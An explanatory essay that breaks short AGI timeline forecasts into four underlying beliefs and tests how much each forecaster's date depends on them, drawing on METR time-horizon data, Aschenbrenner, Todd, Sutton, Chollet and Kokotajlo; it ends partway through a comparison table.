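# Which beliefs short AGI timelines depend on

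## Background: the four beliefs and how to test what depends on them

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist, meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Forecasters usually spread probability over many years and report the median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A timeline counts as short if its median, for AGI or for the full automation of AI research, is about 2031 or earlier. For example, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast in November 2026 that AI would probably become able to do all AI research during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development.

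Many people with short timelines share four beliefs. They think that general methods given more and more compute (computing power) beat hand-built methods. They think that a system which learns to predict data comes to understand what the data describe. They expect compute and algorithmic efficiency to keep growing, and they think scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, track real ability. Whether the forecast depends on one of these beliefs is a separate question from whether the belief is true, though critics often attack a single belief as if the whole forecast depended on it. Testing that dependence requires being clear about what the forecast predicts.

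### The milestones

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI. They range from AI that can do most economically valuable work to AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The review also distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

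The wording of a question also affects forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for when all occupations could be fully automated. A machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, so much of that 69-year gap must come from how the survey worded the questions.

Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly replaces "AGI" with narrower milestones, three of which recur in recent forecasts:

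- **Automated Coder (AC):** AI good enough that a leading lab would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the model's version of the test, the AI works alone in a present-day lab, on 5% of the lab's compute, and matches the whole human coding staff working without AI.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** AI that can do all AI research, so that the lab no longer needs human researchers. Besides coding, this takes research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. A SAR has as much of it as a lab in which every researcher is as good as the best one.
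- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The test is whether it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

TED-AI is the closest of the three to AGI, though it sets a somewhat higher bar, since the comparison is with top experts.

Forecasters disagree about the distance between these milestones as well as about their dates. At the start of 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the model's builders, had median dates for AC of late 2029 and early 2032, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Their medians for TED-AI were December 2030 and January 2035. So Kokotajlo allowed about one year between the two milestones and Lifland about three. Anyone who set Kokotajlo's date for TED-AI beside Lifland's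 date for AC would have found them roughly a year apart, when on TED-AI itself they differed by four. (Both men have since moved to earlier dates.)

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for a related mistake, comparing an old modal year (the single most likely year) with a new median. The median usually comes later because a forecast has a long tail of late dates, so the comparison overstated how much the group's forecast had changed. Forecasts also differ in the conditions they assume. Since August 2026, the group has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, rather than what will happen.

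### Effective compute, time horizon and doubling time

Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Better algorithms reach the same ability with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a lab uses four times as much training compute, and its new algorithms need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

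However, forecasters need a way to measure "the same result". As the AI Futures Project acknowledges, nobody can define effective compute without first choosing a capability metric, because efficiency means the compute needed to reach the same level on that metric. A forecaster who extrapolates effective compute therefore already trusts a benchmark to some degree.

The most widely used metric in recent forecasts is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced because the practical meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times experts on software tasks, runs an AI on the same tasks several times each, and fits a curve for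 the chance of success. With the logarithm of human time as the input, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × 4^(−1/b). If b is 1, that is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work unattended. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average, and a model may do much better or worse on a particular task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed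 at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are more clearly defined than most paid work. The human times are closer to those of a new hire than those of someone who knows the project.

Long time horizons are also hard to measure precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

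Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. If the doubling time stays constant at d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. That factor is 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months and 8 for four months. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a working month of 160 hours takes about 3.7 doublings, which is 26 months at the slower pace and 15 at the faster.

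In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time, or less effective compute, than the one before. Even a small reduction per doubling matters a great deal. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the horizon grows without limit as month 40 approaches. With constant four-month doublings, it would grow about a thousandfold in those 40 months.

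### The four beliefs as propositions

Each of the four beliefs comes in a weak form, which many sceptics accept, and a strong form, which is much easier to doubt.

| Belief | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter lesson | In the long run, general methods that use more compute beat methods built on human knowledge. | The general methods already in use will reach AGI with enough compute and no further major idea. |
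| Prediction as understanding | Learning to predict data gives a model some knowledge of what produced the data, which it can use in new cases. | Good enough prediction produces all the understanding that AGI requires. |
| Trend continuation | Compute and algorithmic efficiency will grow substantially for several more years, perhaps more slowly than now. | Both will grow at recent rates or faster until AGI arrives. |
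| Benchmark validity | AI systems with higher scores are generally better at real work. | Scores follow real ability closely enough that a particular score marks AGI, and extending the trend to that score gives its date. |

The first belief is named after a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, and the essay's claim is closer to the weak form. The weak form could be true even if the strong form is false. For example, AGI might depend on a new way of learning from experience that is itself a general method that improves with compute.

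The strong form of prediction as understanding would fail if a model could predict familiar data almost perfectly and still make errors whenever circumstances changed. The strong form of trend continuation fails as soon as growth in money, chips or electricity slows from its present rate.

A benchmark can rank models correctly even if extrapolations from it are wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. Equal steps on METR's scale are therefore not equally difficult. This is a much bigger problem for predicting a date from the trend than for judging which of two models is better.

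### Dropping a belief

We can test how much a forecast depends on a belief by replacing the belief with its denial, keeping everything else the same, and seeing how far the date or the probability moves. The result can depend on which form of the belief we deny, since denying the strong form of trend continuation means expecting slower growth, while denying the weak form means expecting growth to nearly stop.

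If the forecast barely moves, there are three possible reasons. One is that the belief never affected the date. For example, the AI Futures Project put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion in late 2025, growing 4.1-fold a year. A forecaster could extend that trend until revenue reaches $100 trillion, around the end of 2031. The forecaster may firmly believe that prediction produces understanding, and may even cite that belief, but the calculation doesn't use it.

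Another possibility is that a different belief leads to the same date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses three separate measures to estimate when AC will arrive: time horizon, revenue, and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. All three gave similar dates. A reader who distrusts time horizons can therefore keep the date, but only by trusting one of the other two measures. The same three people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is some evidence, but less than three independent studies would provide.

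Or a weaker version of the belief may be enough. The pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The reason is simple: multiplying all the horizons by the same number leaves their growth rate alone. If AC arrives at some fixed horizon, an error of 2.3 shifts its date by about 1.2 doublings, or five months when the doubling time is four months. For a forecast of that kind the horizons need not be accurate, as long as they are wrong by a similar factor throughout. (ErnestScribbler could not rule out one bias that would change the growth rate, namely that METR timed stronger experts on the harder tasks.)

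A belief is necessary for a forecast if the forecast fails without it, and sufficient if it supports the forecast by itself. People easily mistake one for the other. Continued growth in compute may well be necessary for AGI by 2031, but it cannot be sufficient, because it determines how much compute there will be but not what that compute can achieve.

An invented example shows how the arithmetic goes. Suppose a forecaster thinks that current methods will be enough for AGI by 2031 with probability 0.4. If they are not enough, a new idea arrives in time with probability 0.2. The total is

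0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52

This is a short timeline, since the probability of AGI by 2031 is just over half. If we assume that the first route is closed, so that current methods are certain to fail, only the new idea could produce AGI by then, and the probability falls to 0.2. If we instead assume that the second route is closed, it falls to 0.4. Both routes are therefore necessary for a median of 2031, and neither is sufficient. Yet neither is necessary for a probability of one in five, which many people would consider high enough to act on. Whether the forecast depends on a belief is therefore determined by how much probability the forecast has to keep.

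The example also shows that "keep everything else the same" can hide indirect effects. It leaves the 0.2 unchanged when current methods fail. In practice, their failure might raise that figure by sending money and talent towards new ideas, or lower it by reducing investment.

### Changing one input at a time

When a forecaster has built a mathematical model, the same test has a standard form called one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis. The analyst sets every input to its best estimate, changes one input to a low and then a high value, records the forecast date each time, and resets that input before moving to the next. The forecast depends most on the inputs that shift the date furthest, at least within the ranges the analyst thought plausible.

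METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one input in the AI Futures Model, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the predicted date of AC from 2028 to 2049. The METR researcher considers this a fault in the model, arguing that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate that input well.

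One-at-a-time analysis misses interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. In the invented example, denying the first route alone removes 0.32 and denying the second alone removes 0.12. These add up to 0.44, but denying both routes together removes all 0.52.

Kokotajlo found a much larger interaction in December 2025. When he replaced superexponential growth in the time horizon with plain exponential growth, AC arrived five years later, in 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, in line with recent models, the date moved up to 2030. Someone who had made only the first change would have concluded that a short timeline requires superexponential growth. Kokotajlo also doubted that he should keep the other inputs fixed, because the horizon he required for AC made sense only under a particular interpretation of horizons, and plain exponential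 growth calls for a different one.

The other limit is that the method can test only the model's inputs. Changing them leaves any assumption in the equations in place. The AI Futures Project found such an assumption in its earlier model, published in April 2025 with the scenario *AI 2027*. The equations implied that if AI doubled the pace of software research, the efficiency of AI software would grow twice as fast forever, as though good ideas never became harder to find. The forecasters had not noticed this assumption. Correcting it and lowering their estimates of how much AI would help before it could fully automate coding moved their date for that milestone about two years later.

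## The case for short timelines that uses all four beliefs

Someone who holds all four beliefs can combine them into one argument. If the bitter lesson holds, AGI doesn't require a special insight into intelligence, and if prediction produces understanding, the skills that models gain with scale will be general. Extending current trends gives a date for AGI, and benchmark scores are the evidence that scaling up prediction has worked so far.

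The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote an early version of the argument in *Will scaling work?* (2023), as a debate between two invented characters, Believer and Skeptic. Believer first points out that large language models are simple. They learn from text by predicting the next word or part of a word, and their basic structure fits in a few hundred lines of code. GPT-4 was far better than GPT-3 after a scale-up of only about 100 times. Believer asks why a hard limit should lie exactly between mediocre and advanced reasoning, when models have already passed so many supposed limits.

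Believer then argues that prediction requires understanding. To predict the next paragraph of *The Selfish Gene*, a model has to understand the gene-centred view of evolution, and to continue a short story it has to understand some human psychology. Training on code also makes models better at reasoning in ordinary language, which Believer takes as a sign that they have learned something general about how to think. The case for AGI needs this step because nobody can collect examples of every task in every job. If prediction taught a model only the habits of each kind of text, more compute would improve its imitation without making it able to do work in general.

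As evidence, Believer points out that benchmark performance improved steadily while compute grew by eight orders of magnitude, and expects the next eight to bring similar gains. Patel found much of this persuasive but gave AGI only a 70% chance by 2040. Arguing for a date as early as 2027 also requires estimates of how much more effective compute AGI needs and how fast effective compute is growing.

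### Aschenbrenner's count

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, supplied both in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He called it "strikingly plausible" that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He counted progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so a factor of three is about half an OOM and a factor of 100 is two.

He began by ranking the models by ability. He put GPT-2, from 2019, at roughly the level of a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, at the level of a smart high-school student. His evidence was mostly exams and benchmarks, so this step depends on benchmark validity. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the best score rose from about 5% in 2021 to 50% a year later and over 90% by 2024.

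Next he estimated how much effective compute had grown from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-4 used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. He credited better algorithms with another 1 to 2 OOMs, based partly on image recognition, where the compute needed for a given accuracy had fallen by about half an OOM a year from 2012 to 2021. The total was about 4.5 to 6 OOMs.

He then inferred that another increase of this size would bring an equally large jump in ability. This step relies on something close to the strong form of the bitter lesson, because he assumed that more of the same would be enough. He allowed for a new breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the design behind current language models, but his argument didn't depend on one.

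The predicted year comes from trend continuation. Aschenbrenner expected training compute to grow by 2 more orders of magnitude (OOMs) by the end of 2027, or possibly 3 if a company built a computing cluster costing over $100 billion. He expected about 2 more from better algorithms. The total is 4 to 5 OOMs, and his headline figure of a 100,000-fold increase is the top of that range. The date is very sensitive to the growth rate. If compute and algorithms each add half an OOM a year, 4 OOMs take four years, from 2023 to 2027. At half that rate, they take eight years, and the predicted year becomes 2031.

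The final step is to turn a clever chatbot into an AI that can work like a colleague. Aschenbrenner thought that models had abilities they could not use, because they lacked tools or had no chance to work through a problem before answering. He called removing these limits "unhobbling" and did not count it as effective compute. This step relies on prediction as understanding, because developers can unlock an ability only if earlier training has already produced it. He wrote that the raw intelligence was mostly there in GPT-4.

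The weakest part of the argument is its use of school ages as a scale for models' abilities. Counting OOMs gives the size of the next jump, but the argument relies on the comparison with children to predict what a model could do after it. Aschenbrenner admitted that this comparison was highly imperfect. People who pass doctoral exams can usually do research, but a model might pass the same exams and be unable to do the job. In that case, a jump equal to the last one could end well short of an AI researcher.

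He was more worried about data. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on over 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), while a large web archive held about 30 trillion, not counting duplicates. Repeating the same text helps only up to a point. He wrote that models would plateau without a new method. He expected the labs to find one because insiders were confident, people learn far more from a textbook by attempting the problems than by skimming it, and deep learning had overcome every earlier obstacle. In June 2024 this was mostly a bet, but the labs found such a method within months.

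### Todd's four drivers

Benjamin Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?* makes the case for short timelines. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, published it in March 2025, and Todd updated it in October 2026. He defines AGI a little more strictly than usual, as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than people. He argued that four drivers of progress would all continue until at least 2028.

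Todd's calculation for pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, resembles Aschenbrenner's, with effective compute growing twelvefold a year. At that rate, the 300,000-fold increase between GPT-2 and GPT-4 would happen again by about 2028.

Reinforcement learning was the new method that Aschenbrenner had hoped for. A model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. In 2023 GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that non-experts mostly fail even with Google. In late 2024 OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to a later version of GPT-4, and the resulting model, o1, scored 70%, about the level of people with PhDs in the subject. The method also eases the shortage of data, because a developer can have a model attempt 100,000 maths problems, keep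 the correct solutions and train the next model on them.

Test-time compute is the compute a model uses while working on an answer. When OpenAI let o1 think for up to 100 times longer, its accuracy on coding problems rose steadily.

The last driver is agent scaffolding, software that gives a model memory and tools so that it can carry out long tasks. Small gains in reliability at each step make an agent much more likely to finish a long task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time, but 82% of the time if its per-step reliability rises to 99%.

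Todd also argued that the trends cannot last. He expected shortages of money, electricity, chips and researchers to slow growth from around 2030, unless AI could by then pay for its own development and help with the research. His argument therefore needs the trends to continue for only about five years. In the 2026 update he put a 40% probability on transformative AI within the next few years, 30% on a slower arrival before 2036, and 30% on everything else. He added that these figures could move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. Taken literally, the probabilities imply a median of around the end of 2031, so the timeline of a leading advocate of the case only just counts as short.

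The objection Todd takes most seriously is that AI might become superhuman at mathematics and coding and still be only a tool. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and most jobs consist largely of long, messy tasks that nobody can check quickly. Todd replies that o1 improved at legal reasoning without any apparent training in it, and that METR found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its collection. The METR result is the better evidence, but it concerns only the rate of improvement. If AI started further behind on messy work, it would reach human level later at the same rate.

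### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from about the previous 18 months with what happened. The forecasts came from superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), the public, AI experts, the heads of AI companies and Todd himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company heads were slightly too optimistic, as what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18.

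| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd, August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
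| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd underestimated AI's progress on FrontierMath even though he had been more optimistic than most. He had not expected AI to reach 97% until 2030. Of his five formal forecasts, three were within his stated ranges or on course to be, and two were much too slow. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of 2027.

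He gives two main reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated the first rise more like one from 10% to 12%.

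Forecasters who expected even faster progress, however, overestimated it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

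The record mainly supports the belief that trends will continue. Forecasters who assumed the recent, faster trend would continue did better than those who expected a return to the old one. But the six results in the table are not independent, because a few models produced most of them, and one surprise, how well reinforcement learning worked, could explain much of the table. Also, 18 months of growth don't show what will happen after 2028, when Todd himself thinks growth may slow.

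The record gives weaker support to the bitter lesson. The gains did come from general methods that use a lot of compute, but large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning was a new method that only began to work well after GPT-4. The record therefore fits two views equally well: that existing methods are enough, and that progress needs a new general method every year or two. Todd expects at least one more such method by 2030.

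The forecasts hardly test the belief in prediction as understanding. The biggest surprises were in mathematics and coding, where models had been trained on problems with checkable answers, so the scores don't show how much of the ability came from learning to predict text.

The evidence on benchmark validity is mixed. AI was solving hundreds of open problems in mathematics within weeks of reaching 94% on FrontierMath, so in that field the scores did reflect real ability. Todd had instead expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The lack of large effects could mean that high scores overstate how useful AI is in ordinary jobs, or just that employers are slow to adopt it.

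### Where the argument is a chain

Aschenbrenner's version of the argument needs all four beliefs to be true. Effective compute has to grow as he projected, that growth has to raise ability as it did before, the ability has to extend beyond what the tests cover, and one more jump has to be enough to reach the level of an AI researcher. If each belief has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so someone can be confident in each belief and still think the argument probably fails.

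Several steps in Todd's version can succeed in more than one way. When pretraining seemed to be slowing in 2024, reinforcement learning kept progress going. General skills might come from predicting text, or from training on a wide enough range of tasks. If two independent routes each have a 60% chance of working, there is an 84% chance that at least one works.

Revenue growth is also evidence, and it doesn't rely on benchmark scores. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Frontier AI revenue is about $100 billion a year and growing just over threefold annually. At that rate it would reach $10 trillion around 2030, which he thinks would take something close to AGI. This calculation depends on trend continuation as much as Aschenbrenner's does.

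The four drivers partly depend on one another. Reinforcement learning needs a pretrained model that already gets some answers right, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. Longer thinking and scaffolding help only if the model is reliable enough not to go wrong along the way. All four also need compute. In 2024 reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute, so developers could expand it much faster than their total supply. It now uses most of that compute, so it can grow only about as fast as the total. If compute growth slowed, all four drivers would therefore weaken at once. In Todd's argument, the main thing that could make up for this is AI speeding up AI research.

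## Short timelines held by people who reject part of the case

Richard Sutton, François Chollet, Steven Byrnes and Ilya Sutskever all deny that language models will become AGI just by being scaled up. People who doubt short timelines often quote them, yet all four think AGI could exist by about 2030. Only Chollet has a short timeline by the definition used here. Daniel Kokotajlo grants that two of the gaps these critics point to may be real, but he keeps a short timeline because he thinks AI could do AI research despite them.

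### Sutton's objection to language models

Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, still holds the weak form of the bitter lesson, but he doubts that language models are the kind of general method that works best in the long run. The Tech (2026) reported from a lecture that he considers them both an example of the bitter lesson and a counterexample, because they use enormous amounts of compute but also depend on the human knowledge in their training data.

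Sutton also rejects the idea that predicting text produces understanding. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Patel suggested that a model must have built a picture of the world to predict trillions of words of internet text. Sutton answered that such a model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. An animal that acts on a wrong prediction sees the result and adjusts, but a language model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change when it gets an unexpected reply. Sutton thinks an agent builds its model of the world by predicting the results of its own actions, not by predicting text.

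Patel objected that labs already train language models with reinforcement learning, which gives the models goals such as solving a maths problem, and that the models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is unusual because a computer can work out the consequences of a mathematical step, whereas it has to learn the consequences of an action in the physical world. Patel also asked why a language model couldn't be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton accepted that nothing rules this out in principle, but argued that, historically, researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it and then lose to more scalable methods. That is a reason to bet against language models in the long run, but it has little bearing on whether they reach AGI first.

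In July 2026 Sutton founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". The two men sounded less hostile to language models in a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton said fluent use of language was 20 to 25% of intelligence. Javed said labs could do as much pretraining as they liked, but his big disagreement was with stopping the learning once people start using the model. He and Sutton want continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from each new experience while people use it.

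The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on a single new example tends to damage what it already knew. Sutton calls this "totally curable" and proposes two changes. First, the network would learn a separate step size for each weight, which sets how far that weight moves in an update. Most weights would then hardly move, so old knowledge would survive. Second, the network would keep gaining new units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually uses up the randomness it starts with. Sutton hopes to combine the two within a couple of years.

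Javed doubts that a lab could apply these methods to a finished model, but he thinks it could train a new one with them from the start. If he is right, existing labs could adopt the missing algorithm in a later training run. The problem Sutton raises would then delay AGI much less than if labs had to abandon language models.

### Dates that wait for a new idea

Sutton's own timeline is not short. In March 2025 he put the chance of human-like intelligence at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, according to BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*. In slides for an earlier talk, which are on the Future of Life Institute's website, he gave the same figures and a 10% chance that nobody ever creates human-level AI.

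He has not clearly revised them since. At a conference in China in July 2026, he said that nobody could yet build OaK, his new design for an AI agent, and that AGI might take another five, ten or even 20 years (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, in Chinese). The same day he told journalists that the median estimate for AGI was 2040, though it could come ten years earlier or 20 years later. However, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026) reports that he presented this as the industry's estimate rather than his own.

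Sutton's odds of 2025 work out at a nearly constant chance of success, about 5% a year until 2030 and 4% a year in the decade after. This is roughly what one would expect from somebody who is waiting for an idea rather than extending a trend. A short timeline would need a much higher chance. For a median at the end of 2031, five years away, the yearly chance h has to satisfy

(1 − h)^5 = 0.5

which makes h about 13%, or roughly three times Sutton's figure.

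Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also thinks AGI requires a new idea, although he believes that predicting text well requires understanding. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said that an age of research was beginning. He thought another hundredfold scale-up would make a difference but not transform what AI can do, because current models generalise much worse than people. At half an order of magnitude a year, the rate Aschenbrenner assumed for training compute, a hundredfold increase takes four years. On Sutskever's view, scaling alone would therefore not produce AGI this decade.

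He expected a system that learns as well as a person, and becomes superhuman as a result, in five to 20 years, or between late 2030 and late 2045. He gave no median. Even the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, ten years, falls in 2035, so only the early end of his range is short. He also thought that companies could earn enormous revenue from methods that had stalled. If so, the revenue trend that Todd extrapolates could continue for years without leading to AGI.

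Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects language models to level off and a learning method closer to the brain's to replace them. In 2025 he guessed that this was probably five to 25 years away, or about 2030 to 2050, while stressing that nobody knows. That isn't a short timeline, but it barely depends on current trends continuing. He thinks the new method will need very little compute by present standards, so he would have little reason to change his forecast if the world's supply of chips stopped growing.

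Sutton and Javed come close to this view. They want to run a model with a trillion weights on 20 watts within five to ten years. Sutton estimates that hardware improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so the plan is plausible only if such a model could run on 2,000 watts today. Javed thinks the right algorithm could already run it on less power.

For people who expect something else to overtake current AI methods, shortages of money or electricity are a weak reason to expect AGI late. But they also can't rely on the main evidence for an early date, because the trends in compute and benchmark scores come from current methods.

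### Chollet's short timeline

Chollet created ARC-AGI, a family of tests built around unfamiliar puzzles. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". The same year, he said that his estimate for AGI had shortened from about ten years to about five, or around 2030. That is a short timeline, though he gave the figure in conversation rather than as a worked-out distribution.

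The two statements are compatible because labs scale up more than pretraining. Chollet accepted that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which adapt to a problem while working on it, made a real advance on his tests. He wants to combine deep learning with program synthesis, in which a system searches for a program that solves a new problem. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compares the systems he expects to human programmers, who work out new solutions for themselves. Chollet therefore denies something that Todd doesn't assert in his case for short timelines, which relies on reinforcement learning and test-time compute as well as pretraining.

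Chollet also means something different by AGI. ARC Prize, the organisation behind his tests, defines it as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans. By this standard, intelligence is the ability to pick up new skills from limited experience, and a developer with unlimited training data can make a system highly skilled without giving it that ability.

A system that learned as efficiently as a person would probably master most jobs before long. But a system might do nearly all cognitive work after vast amounts of training and still learn less efficiently than a person. AI that can do this work could therefore arrive well before AI that meets Chollet's definition.

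### Kokotajlo's way round the gaps

Writing for the AI Futures Project in December 2025, Kokotajlo said he was unimpressed by most discussion of the limits of current methods, because deep learning had overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. He made an exception for continual learning and for data efficiency, which is how little data a system needs to learn something. Labs had made some progress on both, but he said he didn't know how soon they would reach human level. He would not have been very surprised if they had covered only a small fraction of the distance, but he also thought they might get there within a few years.

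His timeline stays short because he doubts that AI must have either ability before it can dramatically speed up AI research. Labs could train much larger versions of current systems on far more varied tasks, many of them far longer than today's. He found it "quite plausible" that the resulting systems could do all or almost all AI research.

Kokotajlo suggested ways for such systems to work around their weaknesses. If a model needed more examples than a person to learn a job, a lab could pool the experience of all its copies. The copies could keep notes in huge file systems instead of learning continually, while the lab regularly updated their weights and built new training tasks for skills they lacked. He expected new methods that close these gaps to come soon after research sped up.

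The invented example from the background section shows how this affects a forecast. There, current methods were enough for AGI by 2031 with probability 0.4, and if they were not, a new idea arrived in time with probability 0.2. Kokotajlo's argument is a reason to raise the 0.2, because current methods could do much of the searching. If it rises to 0.5, the total becomes

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

Someone who is certain that current methods can never be AGI themselves would still give AGI a 0.5 probability of arriving by 2031, just enough to make that year the median. The forecast still uses the strong form of the bitter lesson, but it only needs current methods to be good enough to do AI research.

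Pooling experience, as Kokotajlo proposes, may help more with coding than with research taste. The coding tool Cursor does something similar, updating some of its models with data from thousands of users or more, and Javed accepts this as a form of continual learning. But he says that most learners have only a single stream of experience, and that current algorithms destroy old knowledge when they learn from one. AI research includes both situations. Thousands of agents writing and debugging experiments would produce plenty of similar data to pool. Decisions about which large training run to attempt next are much rarer, and a lab may have few past examples to learn from.

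AI research avoids part of Sutton's objection. He thinks a machine has to learn what its actions do by trying them, and an AI doing this research could do that because its experiments run on computers. It could make far more attempts than a robot or a company manager, though large experiments would still be slow and expensive.

Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was then about the end of 2030, but he gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

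### The forecasters compared

The table shows how much of each belief the five forecasters accept or need.

| Forecaster | Bitter lesson | Prediction as understanding | Trend continuation | Benchmark validity | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Weak form | Yes for an agent's own experience, no for text | Needs computing to keep getting cheaper | Doubts that high scores show generalisation | Human-like intelligence: 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040. Not short |
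| Chollet | Rejects the strong form for pretraining | Rejects the strong form | Doesn't think scale is what is missing | Trusts only tests that training data cannot "buy" | Human-level learning efficiency: around 2030. Short |
| Byrnes | Rejects the strong form | Rejects the strong form | Hardly needs it | Hardly needs it | Brain-like AGI: about 2030 to 2050. Not short |
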